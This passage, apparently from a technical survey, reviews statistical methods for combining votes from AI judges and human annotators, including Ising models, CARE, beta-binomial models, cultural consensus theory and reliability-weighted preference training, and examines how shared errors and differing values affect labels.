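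$$P(\text{judge } j \text{ votes "yes"} \mid y, z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(g_j^{(y)} + \lambda_j z)}}.$$

Here $y$ is the true answer, $g_j^{(y)}$ is judge $j$'s usual tendency to vote "yes" given that answer, and the loading $\lambda_j$ sets how strongly the trait $z$ affects that judge. Suppose "yes" means that the longer response is better, and $z$ measures how impressive its formatting looks. A judge with a loading of 1 who votes "yes" 80% of the time at $z = 0$ would do so 92% of the time at $z = 1$ and 60% at $z = -1$. If the loading has opposite signs for the two true answers, the trait instead makes the judge more or less accurate, as difficulty does.

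The model adds one unknown per labeler, or two if loadings may depend on the true answer. The table uses the second version, and counts pairwise terms separately for each true answer:

| Labelers | Data points | Unknowns: independence | Unknowns: shared trait | Unknowns: every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 13 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 17 | 21 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 21 | 31 |
| 6 | 63 | 13 | 25 | 43 |
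| 9 | 511 | 19 | 37 | 91 |

A model with a single trait has fewer unknowns to estimate because it assumes that one cause explains all the shared errors. It would fit badly if some judges shared a preference for longer responses and others shared a weakness in arithmetic.

### The Ising model

Balasubramanian and colleagues' main proposal borrows the Ising model from the physics of magnets, where neighboring atoms tend to line up. If $x_j$ is 1 when judge $j$ votes "yes" and 0 otherwise, the probability of a whole pattern of votes is

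$$P(x \mid y) = \frac{1}{Z_y}\exp\Big(\sum_{j} x_j\, h_j(y) + \sum_{j<k} x_j x_k\, w_{jk}(y)\Big).$$

The field $h_j(y)$ sets how readily judge $j$ votes "yes", and $Z_y$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The coupling $w_{jk}(y)$ links judges $j$ and $k$. If it is 1.1, a "yes" from either judge triples the odds of a "yes" from the other, with the true answer and everyone else's votes held fixed. Setting all the couplings to zero gives the Dawid–Skene model for two answers.

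Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into the log odds that "yes" is right:

$$\beta_0 + \sum_{j} \beta_j x_j + \sum_{j<k} \beta_{jk}\, x_j x_k, \qquad \beta_{jk} = w_{jk}(1) - w_{jk}(0).$$

If the couplings are the same for both true answers, every $\beta_{jk}$ is zero and the best rule is a weighted vote, though its weights differ from those of Dawid–Skene. If they depend on the true answer, the products $x_j x_k$ remain and the rule is quadratic, so two "yes" votes together can count for more or less than the sum of their separate weights.

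Suppose two judges compare pairs of responses, and the longer response is better in half of the pairs. When the longer response is better, each judge votes for it 80% of the time, independently of the other. When the shorter response is better, each judge is wrong 30% of the time, usually on the same pairs.

| Votes for the longer response | Frequency if longer is better | Frequency if shorter is better | Chance that longer is better | Chance assuming independence |
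|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges | 64% | 25% | 72% | 88% |
| Only judge A | 16% | 5% | 76% | 43% |
| Only judge B | 16% | 5% | 76% | 43% |
| Neither | 4% | 65% | 6% | 8% |

A split vote is stronger evidence that the longer response is better than two votes for it, because the judges rarely split when the shorter response is better. A weighted sum of the votes with fixed weights cannot reproduce this pattern. Using the correct probabilities to choose the likelier answer is right 80.5% of the time. The rule that assumes independence is right 69.5% of the time, even though it uses the judges' true error rates. Following either judge alone would be right 75% of the time.

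Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that such a loss can persist however many judges vote. Their theorem covers a panel in which every judge is better than chance, but nearly all of them are sometimes wrong together. In one of their simulated settings, "yes" is the right answer 70% of the time. The formulas imply that when "no" is right, about 84% of a very large panel votes "no". When "yes" is right, about 98% of the panel votes together, for "yes" in 19 cases out of 20 and for "no" in the rest. A rule that assumes the judges err independently gets this last group wrong, which is 3.7% of all items. The best rule makes almost no mistakes, because it treats a near-unanimous "no" as evidence for "yes".

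That rule works only if someone knows which true answer produces the landslides. The theorem assumes the true probabilities are known, and Balasubramanian and colleagues leave open whether fitting the model to unlabeled votes would find them. In the previous section's example of two AI judges and two people, each of the two opposite explanations is an Ising model whose couplings are the same for both true answers, so we could not choose between them by fitting an Ising model.

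Assuming independence can also cause extreme overconfidence while barely reducing accuracy. In another example from the paper, for one pattern of votes from three judges, the independence rule gives "yes" a probability of 97%, when the correct figure is 4%. But that pattern occurs on only about one item in 400. Over all eight patterns, the independence rule is right 84% of the time, compared with 86% for the best rule.

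### Results with six AI judges

The researchers tested the model on six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and two Llama 4 models. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a news summary was good. An EM-type algorithm fitted each model to the votes without the answers, and the table gives the average accuracy over 20 trials:

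| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Weighted vote assuming independence | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Ising, same couplings for both answers | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Ising, couplings that depend on the answer | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

Using the same votes, the more flexible Ising model beat the weighted vote by 7 to 8 points on every task. However, the researchers adjusted the methods' settings by hand "for best performance", which a developer without an answer key could not do in the same way.

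The summarization result also depends on an unusual mismatch between the errors in the bad summaries and the judges' instructions. The errors were factual, but the instructions covered whether a summary was comprehensive, concise, coherent and independent, and never mentioned accuracy. All six judges may have accepted well-written false summaries for that reason. A prompt that mentioned accuracy might have removed some of the shared errors that the model had to correct. None of the three tasks involved comparing two responses.

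### Separating quality from shared biases

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to identify the causes of shared errors, such as a preference for longer answers, and remove their influence. Their method, *CARE*, uses judges' numerical scores, which carry more information than votes. It starts from the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores. If the scores follow a multivariate normal distribution, a zero in the precision matrix means that two judges' scores are independent once the other judges' scores are held fixed.

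CARE splits the precision matrix $\Theta$ into two parts:

$$\Theta = S - L.$$

The sparse part, $S$, has few nonzero entries and represents direct links between judges, such as two versions of one model. The low-rank part, $L$, represents a few hidden factors that affect many judges, including quality and any shared biases. The algorithm finds $S$ and $L$ by minimizing the mismatch with the observed matrix plus penalties for direct links and hidden factors.

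CARE-SVD, the simpler version, uses the main directions of $L$ to estimate how strongly each judge responds to each factor. The proof that this recovers the factors requires their loadings to be orthogonal. This holds if, for example, each judge responds to quality or to length but never to both, though real judges often respond to both.

CARE-Tensor avoids that requirement. It uses $S$ to sort the judges into three groups with no strong direct links between them, then analyzes how the groups' scores vary together, much as the three-labeler formulas do. With one bias, there are four hidden states, because a response can be good or bad and can have or lack the feature that triggers the bias. This tensor step estimates how common each state is and what scores the judges give in it. It requires the groups' scores to be independent once quality and the bias are fixed.

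Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 public benchmarks with panels of 11 to 20 open models of up to 14 billion parameters. On the six benchmarks with numerical ratings, CARE-SVD had a lower average error than every baseline. Its largest reduction relative to the majority vote was 26.8%, on UltraFeedback, where the error fell from 0.851 to 0.623. Averaging the scores gave an error of 0.686, so CARE-SVD's error was about 9% lower than that of averaging.

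The other six benchmarks were one toxicity task and five sets of pairwise preferences. On the preferences, the methods had these accuracies:

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PKU, better | PKU, safer | Stanford preferences | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 51.7% | 70.1% | 69.8% | 62.6% | 60.0% |
| Average score | 55.1% | 72.6% | 71.7% | 63.4% | 68.3% |
| Dawid–Skene | 54.6% | 55.1% | 54.8% | 61.2% | 70.5% |
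| MACE | 55.0% | 73.4% | 73.5% | 58.0% | 70.6% |
| CARE-SVD | 58.0% | 69.1% | 69.0% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| CARE-Tensor | 56.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beat every baseline on four of the five sets, by 1.3 to 9.6 points. CARE-SVD did worse than the majority vote on three, so the choice of version matters. Zhao and colleagues also used the answers for 15% of the data to choose CARE's settings, which would require 750 checked labels for a benchmark of 5,000 comparisons.

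### When the strongest shared factor is a bias

After CARE finds the hidden factors, it has to identify which one represents quality. By default, CARE-SVD chooses the strongest, assuming that quality affects all judges while biases are weaker or limited to a few. CARE-Tensor uses the same direction to decide which hidden states contain the good responses.

The rule worked on the six rating benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues tried treating each factor as "quality", and the strongest factor gave the lowest error on all four benchmarks where they found more than one. On a set of conference reviews, the second factor had a correlation of 0.49 with text length, which suggests that CARE had separated a preference for longer text from quality.

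Another test had more ambiguous results. The researchers added two people and two simple programs, one of them sensitive to length, to a panel of ten AI judges. The length program dominated the second factor, as they had hoped. On the first factor, which they identified as quality, both people had loadings of 0.34, while the four highest AI loadings were between 0.66 and 0.80. This gap could exist because the human ratings were noisy, or because the factor partly represents tastes the AI judges share.

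Suppose four judges respond only to length and two respond only to quality, all equally strongly. Length is then the strongest factor, and CARE-SVD would use it as the measure of quality. A correction for overlapping factors, which Zhao and colleagues found effective on real data, would make the result worse because it subtracts the influence of the other factors from the final weights. The scores of the two judges who respond to quality would then count against the responses they prefer.

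The researchers simulated a similar failure by making most of the judges' scores unrelated to quality. As they strengthened the bias, CARE-SVD's accuracy fell toward chance. CARE-Tensor stayed accurate, but it had two advantages in this test. The researchers specified which judges belonged in which group, and they used a small set of known answers, which they needed to identify which of the factors separated by the tensor step was quality.

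Zhao and colleagues suggest two alternatives to the default. One is to choose the factor that best matches a small set of human ratings. The other is to favor a factor with similar loadings across many judges, which would rule out a bias confined to a few judges but not a preference for length shared by the whole panel. If every judge also gave length the same weight relative to quality, the scores would contain only one factor, a blend of the two, and CARE could not separate length from quality.

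CARE can still reduce the effect of known manipulations. Adding a fake citation to responses changed CARE-SVD's combined scores by an average of 0.23 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.33 for plain averaging. When the researchers replaced answers with "Thought process:", the majority vote accepted 67% of them as correct and CARE-Tensor accepted none. When they used "Solution" instead, the majority vote accepted 56% and CARE-Tensor accepted 37%.

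### Repeated answers from one judge

Asking one AI judge the same question several times gives less information than asking several independent judges, because a judge that misreads a response once is likely to misread it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* had seven open models each check answers to reasoning questions ten times under three sets of instructions. On the balanced half of the benchmark, the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer was between 0.50 and 0.93. By the formula for the effective number of votes, ten verdicts were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

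The ordinary latent class model treats the ten answers as independent. The paper's alternative, a beta-binomial model, gives each item its own chance of acceptance. These chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1, and vary around the judge's sensitivity for correct items and its false-positive rate for incorrect ones. An added parameter, the correlation $\rho$, sets how widely they vary. The four unknowns are therefore prevalence, sensitivity, the false-positive rate and $\rho$. Four answers per item give four data points but can leave two possible solutions, while five answers are enough for almost all values of the unknowns.

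The researchers fitted both models without the human labels in 42 combinations of judge, instructions and benchmark. The ordinary model always underestimated the judge's total error, and its 95% interval for the false-positive rate never contained the value calculated from the labels. On the balanced half, the beta-binomial model's intervals contained the true rate 90% of the time, but they averaged 53 percentage points wide, compared with 4 for the ordinary model. The beta-binomial model's main improvement was therefore that its intervals no longer understated the uncertainty so badly.

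The beta-binomial model still greatly underestimated error at the highest correlations. In simulations with ten answers per item, a true sensitivity of 90% and a true specificity of 85%, the two error rates summed to 25%. At a correlation of 0.5, the beta-binomial model underestimated this total by 1.6 percentage points and the ordinary model by 8.7. At 0.9, they underestimated it by 18.7 and 21.7 points, respectively. At that correlation, verdicts were about 86% accurate whether they came from either model, a majority vote or a single answer.

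If a judge gives the same wrong answer ten times, the record looks the same as it would for ten correct answers. The beta-binomial model can estimate how common such cases are only by assuming a particular shape for the variation between items, and it cannot identify which unanimous answers are wrong.

### Why better aggregation helped some panels and not others

The gains for the Ising model and CARE seem to conflict with the nine-judge study described earlier, in which better aggregation barely helped. Part of the difference is that the nine-judge study had less room for improvement. Its majority vote was already right on 93% of pairwise preferences, compared with 60% to 80% of items in the Ising study and 52% to 70% of preferences in the CARE study. CARE also used scores, which, unlike votes, can distinguish a narrow preference from a strong one.

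A model of shared errors can improve the verdicts when some judges are more redundant than others, or when shared errors are more common for one true answer than for the other. If all judges are equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated, the only useful information in the votes is how many judges chose each response. If the responses are also in random order, the majority verdict is normally the best one, and the model can only correct the confidence placed in it. The nine-judge panel was fairly close to this case, because judges from different companies shared errors almost as often as judges from the same company.

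Neither Balasubramanian and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues compare their methods with the best single judge on the main benchmarks. In the nine-judge study, the best single judge beat the majority vote by 2.8 points on pairwise preferences. CARE's panels mixed models of very different sizes, so some of its gain over the majority vote may have come from giving less weight to weak judges. On Chatbot Arena, CARE's better version reached 58%, while Sun and colleagues' best single judge, a model with around 70 billion parameters, reached 71% on their sample from the same source. The samples differ, but a gap that large suggests a stronger judge could help more than a better model of a weak panel's errors. A developer with the 750 checked labels that CARE used for tuning could also measure each judge's accuracy directly, with a standard error of less than two percentage points.

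## Can such a model tell different values from mistakes?

Suppose half the comparisons in a dataset turn on facts and half on values, such as whether advice should be blunt or tactful. On the values half, a minority of annotators prefers the opposite response from the majority. Everyone reports their own view correctly 90% of the time. If a model with one true answer per comparison settles on the majority's view, its accuracy estimate for a minority annotator will be

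$$0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.10 = 50\%.$$

Random guessing would get the same score, so the log-odds rule gives this annotator's votes a weight of zero, even on the factual comparisons, where they are as accurate as anyone's. If values decided 60% of the comparisons, the estimated accuracy would fall to 42%, and the rule would treat each vote as evidence for the opposite answer.

With only one such annotator on the panel, nothing in the votes contradicts the rating, because the annotator agrees with each member of the majority exactly half the time, as someone choosing at random would. Two minority annotators would stand out, because they would agree with each other on 82% of comparisons when the model predicts about 50%. But shared errors also cause unexpected agreement, so the developer couldn't tell from this whether the two share values or mistakes.

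Sorting the comparisons by subject would help more. If someone marked which comparisons depend on values and the developer fitted the model to each half separately, the minority annotator would score 90% on facts and 10% on values. The developer couldn't work out which comparisons to mark from the votes alone.

### Testing for a single answer key

Anthropologists faced a similar problem when they asked people about their own culture. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) set out to infer a community's shared beliefs without knowing in advance what the answers were or which informants knew them. Their cultural consensus theory defines the correct answer as the one the culture shares.

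An informant $i$ knows the answer to a question with probability $D_i$, called cultural competence, and otherwise guesses among $L$ possible answers. Two informants then give the same answer with probability

$$M_{ij} = D_i D_j + \frac{1 - D_i D_j}{L}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{L M_{ij} - 1}{L - 1} = D_i D_j.$$

With two possible answers, the left side of the second equation is the agreement rate minus the disagreement rate. Competence then equals reliability (twice the accuracy minus one), and these are the equations of the three-labeler method.

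The theory also provides a test of whether a single answer key exists. The theory assumes that one key applies to everyone, informants answer independently given that key, and each informant is equally competent on all questions. If these assumptions hold, a table of the corrected match rates between all pairs of informants should contain only one pattern apart from noise. Romney and colleagues check this with the table's eigenvalues, which measure how much of the table each separate pattern explains. The first eigenvalue should be several times larger than the second, and every informant's estimated competence should be positive.

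They tried the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions. The first eigenvalue was 13.95 and the second was 2.71. Competence estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with the students' scores on the real answer key, and the inferred key was right on 39 of the 40 questions. It was wrong on the other because most students thought that the star of *Spartacus* was named Burton, which shows that a panel can pass the eigenvalue test while sharing a mistake.

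In Guatemala, a single answer key fit people's beliefs about contagion but not their beliefs about remedies. When 24 people said which of 27 diseases were contagious, the first pattern explained 69% of the variance and the second 8%. When 23 people said which diseases needed hot or cold remedies, the first two patterns explained 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people had negative values on the first. The researchers analyzed the other 12 separately and still found no single key. They concluded that these people had no coherent set of shared beliefs about remedies. They also wrote that the theory does not cover "idiosyncratic preferences", which would need other models.

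A panel can pass the test even when its annotators hold different values. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) states a common rule of thumb, that the first eigenvalue should be more than three times the second. Suppose 32 of 40 annotators in the opening example belong to the majority and 8 to the minority. The corrected match rate is 0.64 within each group and zero between them, so the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second is about 4, the ratio of the group sizes. The panel passes, although a fifth of its members hold different values and the model gives them a competence of zero.

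Even two groups of equal size can pass. If only a fifth of the comparisons depended on values, the corrected match rate between the groups would be 0.64 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 0.384. The ratio would then be about (0.64 + 0.384) / (0.64 − 0.384), which is also 4, and everyone would have positive competence.

### Models with several answer keys

Later versions of the theory allow for several keys. In the model of Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, each informant follows one key, and the correlation between two informants' answers is a product of three terms:

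$$\rho_{ij} = \rho(i, \text{key of } i) \times \rho(j, \text{key of } j) \times \rho(\text{key of } i, \text{key of } j).$$

If everyone has the same key, the last term is 1 and the table has one large eigenvalue. If there are several keys, the table usually has one large eigenvalue for each. To choose the number of keys, a researcher plots the eigenvalues, fits models with several plausible numbers of keys, and generates artificial data from each fitted model. The best choice is the smallest number of keys whose artificial data reproduce the plot.

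In a simulation with three groups of 20 people and 30 questions, the method put everyone in the correct group. Groups of six were sometimes enough with 30 questions, as were groups of 25 with nine questions. But Anders and colleagues warn that a group may not produce its own large eigenvalue if it is much smaller than the largest group or if its answer key is very similar to another group's. Both conditions are likely in preference data, where people with different values may still agree on most comparisons. Anders and Batchelder (2015), in *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case*, developed a version for ratings on an ordered scale, such as one to five stars.

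With enough minority annotators, a model with two keys would fix the problem in the opening example by rating everyone at 90% against their own group's key. But annotators who took "more complete" to mean "longer" would also get their own key, as would annotators who copied the same AI judge. Anders and colleagues note that their model estimates the truth within each culture, whereas models built to find a ground truth combine everyone's answers. A developer could use their model to detect that two groups exist, but not to determine whether one of them is mistaken.

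### Do AI judges divide the way people do?

A developer might hope to find value-laden comparisons by checking where AI judges disagree. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) tested whether language models reproduce human disagreement on the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. They had ten models answer as people from ten countries, with six prompts each, and applied consensus theory separately to the models' answers and the human answers in 12 subject areas.

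The models usually agreed with one another more than people did. The first pattern explained more of the variance among models than among people in 10 of the 12 areas in five ethnically diverse countries, and in 8 of the 12 in five countries that were more homogeneous. The models' consensus was stronger than people's on both religious values and science and technology, but it matched people's consensus on 80–100% of the questions about religious values and only 36–48% of those about science and technology. The models therefore agreed with one another on science and technology answers that people in those countries did not share. On happiness, however, the models agreed less than people did, especially in the homogeneous countries.

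Some of the extra agreement may come from the design, because the six respondents were prompts to one model and so were not independent. The questions were also about beliefs and values, not about which response is better. Even so, unanimity among AI judges is weak evidence that people would agree.

Giving one model several personas doesn't solve the problem. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, a panel of four personas for each of 20 countries answered 310 moral dilemmas. All 20 panels passed the eigenvalue test, with a median ratio above 22, and pairs of personas agreed on about 95% of dilemmas. The paper presents this as evidence of a coherent consensus with some disagreement, since the four personas split on about one dilemma in ten. But all the personas in a panel ran on the same model, which could produce a high ratio whatever people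 in that country believe.

### Why groups require several votes from each person

Developers could also train a reward model that gives each group its own scores. In this mixture model, the chance that a random annotator prefers A to B is the average of the groups' Bradley–Terry probabilities, weighted by group size. But different sets of groups can produce the same votes.

*MoPLEx* (2026) gives an example with four responses and two groups of equal size. Each cell below lists a group's ranking from best to worst:

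| | Half of the annotators | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| First explanation | A, B, C, D | B, A, D, C |
| Second explanation | A, B, D, C | B, A, C, D |

Under both explanations, half the annotators prefer A to B, half prefer C to D, and everyone prefers A and B to C and D. The explanations differ only in whether the annotators who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. A developer with one vote from each annotator can't tell which is true, however many annotators there are. Having each annotator rank three of the responses wouldn't help either, because no set of three contains both disputed pairs. A developer who asked each annotator about both pairs could tell the explanations apart.

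The same limit holds for the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. A mixture of $k$ groups is not identifiable from rankings of $2k - 1$ or fewer responses. For two groups, *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) proves that rankings of four responses are enough. In *MoPLEx*'s simulations with three or four groups, a mixture fitted to pairwise comparisons did no better than random guessing.

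*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) describes an exception in which two groups are identifiable for almost all possible scores if people compare every pair among at least five options. This is plausible because five options give 10 win rates for 9 unknowns: four free scores for each group and the groups' relative size. Four options give only 6 win rates for 7 unknowns. The result relies on the exact shape of the Bradley–Terry curve and on many comparisons of the same options. It may suit a leaderboard of language models, but a typical preference dataset has only one pair of responses for each prompt.

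Without knowing which annotator cast which vote, a developer can't even measure how much people's preferences vary. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no method in a broad class, including maximum likelihood, can do so consistently.

Collecting several votes per person also matters when some people care more than others. Suppose 60% of users score model A two points above model B on the Bradley–Terry scale, while 40% score B five points above A. A wins 53% of votes, but B's average score is 0.8 points higher. A would also win 53% if every user scored it about 0.1 points above B, so one vote per user can't distinguish the two cases.

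Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, prove that the number of repeated votes needed from the same user on the same task grows only with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in average score between two models. A simpler method, which estimates each user's scores and averages them, needs a number of repeats that grows at least as fast as $1/\Delta^2$. Both results assume the developer already knows how noisy people's votes are. Existing data may fall short of even the smaller requirement. Aiyer and Shao note that an early Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three per user on average, and those votes were not repeats of the same comparison.

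### Lasting disagreement and passing noise

Repeated votes can also separate stable views from random slips. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) code votes as +1 and −1 and describe each comparison with three quantities. The first, $\mu$, is the average vote. The second, $\tau$, is lasting disagreement, measured as the variance between annotators' own average votes. The third, $\alpha$, is the share of responses that would be ties, refusals or "can't compare" if the form allowed them.

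They prove that anonymous forced choices determine only $\mu$. An even split could mean that everyone votes at random, that two equal camps have firm and opposite preferences, or that everyone sees a tie and has to pick something. With a 70–30 split, $\tau$ could be anything from 0 to 0.84. All of this assumes that people who see a tie choose evenly between the two responses. If they don't, the votes don't determine the average preference either.

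Asking the same annotators again identifies $\tau$, through a simple relation:

$$P(\text{two annotators disagree}) - P(\text{one annotator's two votes differ}) = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

In the opening example, with a minority of 40%, the rates would be:

| | Factual comparisons | Values comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators disagree | 18.0% | 48.7% |
| One annotator's two votes differ | 18.0% | 18.0% |
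| Difference | 0 | 30.7 points |

Allowing annotators to answer "tie" or abstain identifies $\alpha$. A developer who collects both kinds of data can therefore distinguish all three situations that can produce an even split.

Estimating $\tau$ for a single comparison takes many votes. Saravanan and colleagues simulated 512 anonymous votes on each comparison and up to 64 repeated pairs. But a developer could estimate a dataset's overall level of lasting disagreement by averaging the differences over many comparisons, with only two annotators and one repeat on each. The repeats must be far enough apart that annotators don't remember their first vote, because someone who simply repeats it will appear to have a firmer view than they do.

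The same idea provides a fairer check on individual annotators. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose giving annotators some comparisons twice instead of checking them against an expert. If an annotator judges a share $\eta$ of comparisons carefully and flips a coin on the rest, two votes on the same comparison agree with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2},$$

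where $\delta$ allows for some wavering even when the annotator is careful. In the opening example, every annotator would agree with themselves 82% of the time, whichever group they belonged to, while a coin-flipper would do so 50% of the time. An expert who shared the majority's values would agree with a minority annotator only half the time, and so could not distinguish that person from the coin-flipper.

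Expert checks are also inefficient when most choices are close. On three of four preference datasets, Liu and colleagues calculated that even an ideal expert would need to check 100 to 500 comparisons per annotator to tell careful annotators from careless ones with reasonable confidence.

### Consistent mistakes

Consistency does not prove that a vote reflects a value. An annotator who always chooses the longer response without reading either will give the same answer every time. Liu and colleagues' formula models carelessness as coin-flipping, so this annotator would score as perfectly careful. People can also repeat sincere mistakes, as they did in Studdiford and Lupyan's reasoning experiments.

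A developer could look for coherence across related comparisons. Someone who values tact should prefer tactful advice on many prompts, whereas slips should form no pattern. But a bias or a misread instruction also produces a pattern:

| Cause of an unusual vote | Same vote on a repeat? | Pattern across related comparisons? | What might change the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip or guess | Often not | No | More care |
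| No preference | Often not | No | A "tie" option |
| Different values | Usually | Yes | A change of values |
| Misread guideline | Usually | Yes | A clearer guideline |
| Bias toward length | Usually | Yes | Responses of equal length |

The last three causes produce the same voting patterns, so a developer can tell them apart only by changing something, such as the wording of the guideline, and seeing who changes their vote.

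Information about annotators' reasons or backgrounds can help but can also mislead. An explanation may reveal that someone misread the guideline, or it may be a justification made up afterward. If disagreement follows nationality or political views, different values are a natural explanation, but the groups may also understand a word in the guideline differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each annotator can apply their own reading consistently, so having them label the same items again won't expose the difference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues recommend interviews and differential item functioning analysis, which checks whether people from different groups answer a question differently even when they are alike on the quality the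 question is meant to measure.

More labels don't resolve an ambiguous instruction either. *NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) considers a request to label comments as safe or toxic. The sarcastic comment "That was a brilliant move, genius" is toxic if personal attacks count, and safe if only literal insults do. If the labels would be the same whichever meaning the developer intended, no number of them can reveal that meaning. When the two readings differ on 20% of comments, any method that learns from such labels has an expected error rate of at least 10% under one of the readings.

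The content of the comparisons can help show why labelers disagree. Saravanan and colleagues cite an analysis by Zhang and others (2025), which found that disagreement in preference datasets often comes from underspecified tasks, differences in style or refusals to answer, and not just from annotators' errors. A developer can clarify an underspecified task, but disagreement over whether a model should refuse a request may reflect a real difference in values.

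### Weighting annotators or questioning the labels

Researchers disagree about what to do with contested labels. One approach is to infer a single preference and give more weight to reliable annotators. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) assume that each comparison has a "latent true preference", which they describe as a statistical summary of conflicting labels, not the one objectively correct answer. Their method, RGPO, fits the Dawid–Skene model with three answers (A, B or tie) and scores each annotator by their average accuracy over the three. It drops comparisons whose inferred answer is a tie and gives the others more weight when reliable annotators agree. Under the paper's formula, a comparison that divides reliable annotators evenly still gets at least half the weight of a unanimous one.

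Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on two datasets with several labels per comparison, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They trained two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with three methods that learn directly from preference labels, without a reward model. The table gives win rates against a GPT-4 model on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark scored by an AI judge, with a correction for length. Each cell shows the win rate without RGPO, then with it:

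| Data and training method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6%, 38.3% | 50.8%, 52.0% |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5%, 63.3% | 73.1%, 80.1% |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0%, 42.9% | 54.6%, 55.8% |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8%, 31.8% | 44.3%, 46.4% |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6%, 40.3% | 31.0%, 38.5% |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7%, 38.8% | 47.6%, 48.2% |

RGPO raised all twelve of these scores, and 20 of the 24 on two other measures. Dropping the comparisons annotators felt least confident about helped less. With DPO on MultiPref, dropping them raised Llama's score from 35.6% to 36.1%, while RGPO raised it to 38.3%. The reliability estimates therefore seem useful for deciding which labels to train on.

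These results don't show that the outvoted annotators were wrong. The benchmark's AI judge applies one standard to every answer, so it can't reward a model for serving people with different preferences. RGPO also classed 29% of MultiPref comparisons and 32% of HelpSteer2 comparisons as ties, up from 12% in each dataset when all annotators counted equally. Huang and colleagues regard these as ambiguous cases that would have added noise. But annotators may have firm, opposing preferences in some of these cases, and a model trained without those comparisons learns neither side's view.

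Some of the lowest scores went to annotators who labeled few comparisons, which the researchers attribute to unstable estimates. HelpSteer2 has no annotator names, so they used each label's position in the record instead. A score for that dataset therefore describes a position that many people may have filled.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should first ask whether a label reflects a preference. They distinguish four kinds of response. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no opinion but has to answer. A person forms a constructed preference on the spot, from whatever seems relevant at the time. A measurement artifact comes from a problem with the task, such as confusion about what to rate. Only a genuine preference is reasonably stable. They propose testing whether people give the same answer at different times and when the wording or order changes, and whether their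 answers to related questions are consistent.

Researchers found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person rated in PRISM, the dataset of reactions to chatbot answers. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 44 cases with identical prompts and responses, and attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, 4 to artifacts and only 1 to a genuine but unsettled preference. They had selected these cases because the ratings differed, so the proportions don't describe PRISM as a whole. Unstable ratings on a 100-point scale also don't imply equally unstable choices between two responses.

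They also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. For pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. Removing the less consistent annotators raised the average harm rating by 13 points and reversed the majority's classification for 18.6% of prompts.

Less consistent annotators rated prompts as less harmful, which the researchers interpret as evidence that inconsistency biases the results. But the link could be partly arithmetic, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has much less room to be inconsistent than someone with a more moderate view. Filtering by consistency could therefore remove people with more permissive values, which is the same kind of mistake as rating a minority annotator at 50%. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve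 a reward model.

They also consider the objection that a richer statistical model could treat these inconsistencies as noise. They answer that different causes need different remedies. A developer should discard a non-attitude, rewrite a confusing question, and represent a genuine minority preference. A single noise term would handle all three the same way.

A person may also have a stable view that more than one answer is acceptable. Guerdan and colleagues, whose test of toxicity judges appeared in the first section, call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). Suppose every rater finds both responses acceptable, but 60% pick the shorter one when forced to choose. An AI judge that picks the longer one will be marked wrong against the majority label, although every rater finds that response acceptable. Their framework therefore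 includes in the measurement how to ask for ratings, how to combine them, and how to compare the judge with the result. Weighting the raters by reliability would not correct this error, because their forced choices don't record whether they also find the other response acceptable.

Repeated votes could help decide between these views of contested labels. MultiPref has real annotator identities, so researchers could ask the same annotators to relabel some of the comparisons that RGPO reclassified as ties. If the annotators changed their votes about as often as they had disagreed with one another, Huang and colleagues would have good reason to treat the disagreement as noise. If most kept their original votes, researchers would still need to find out whether the annotators had different values or had misread the question.

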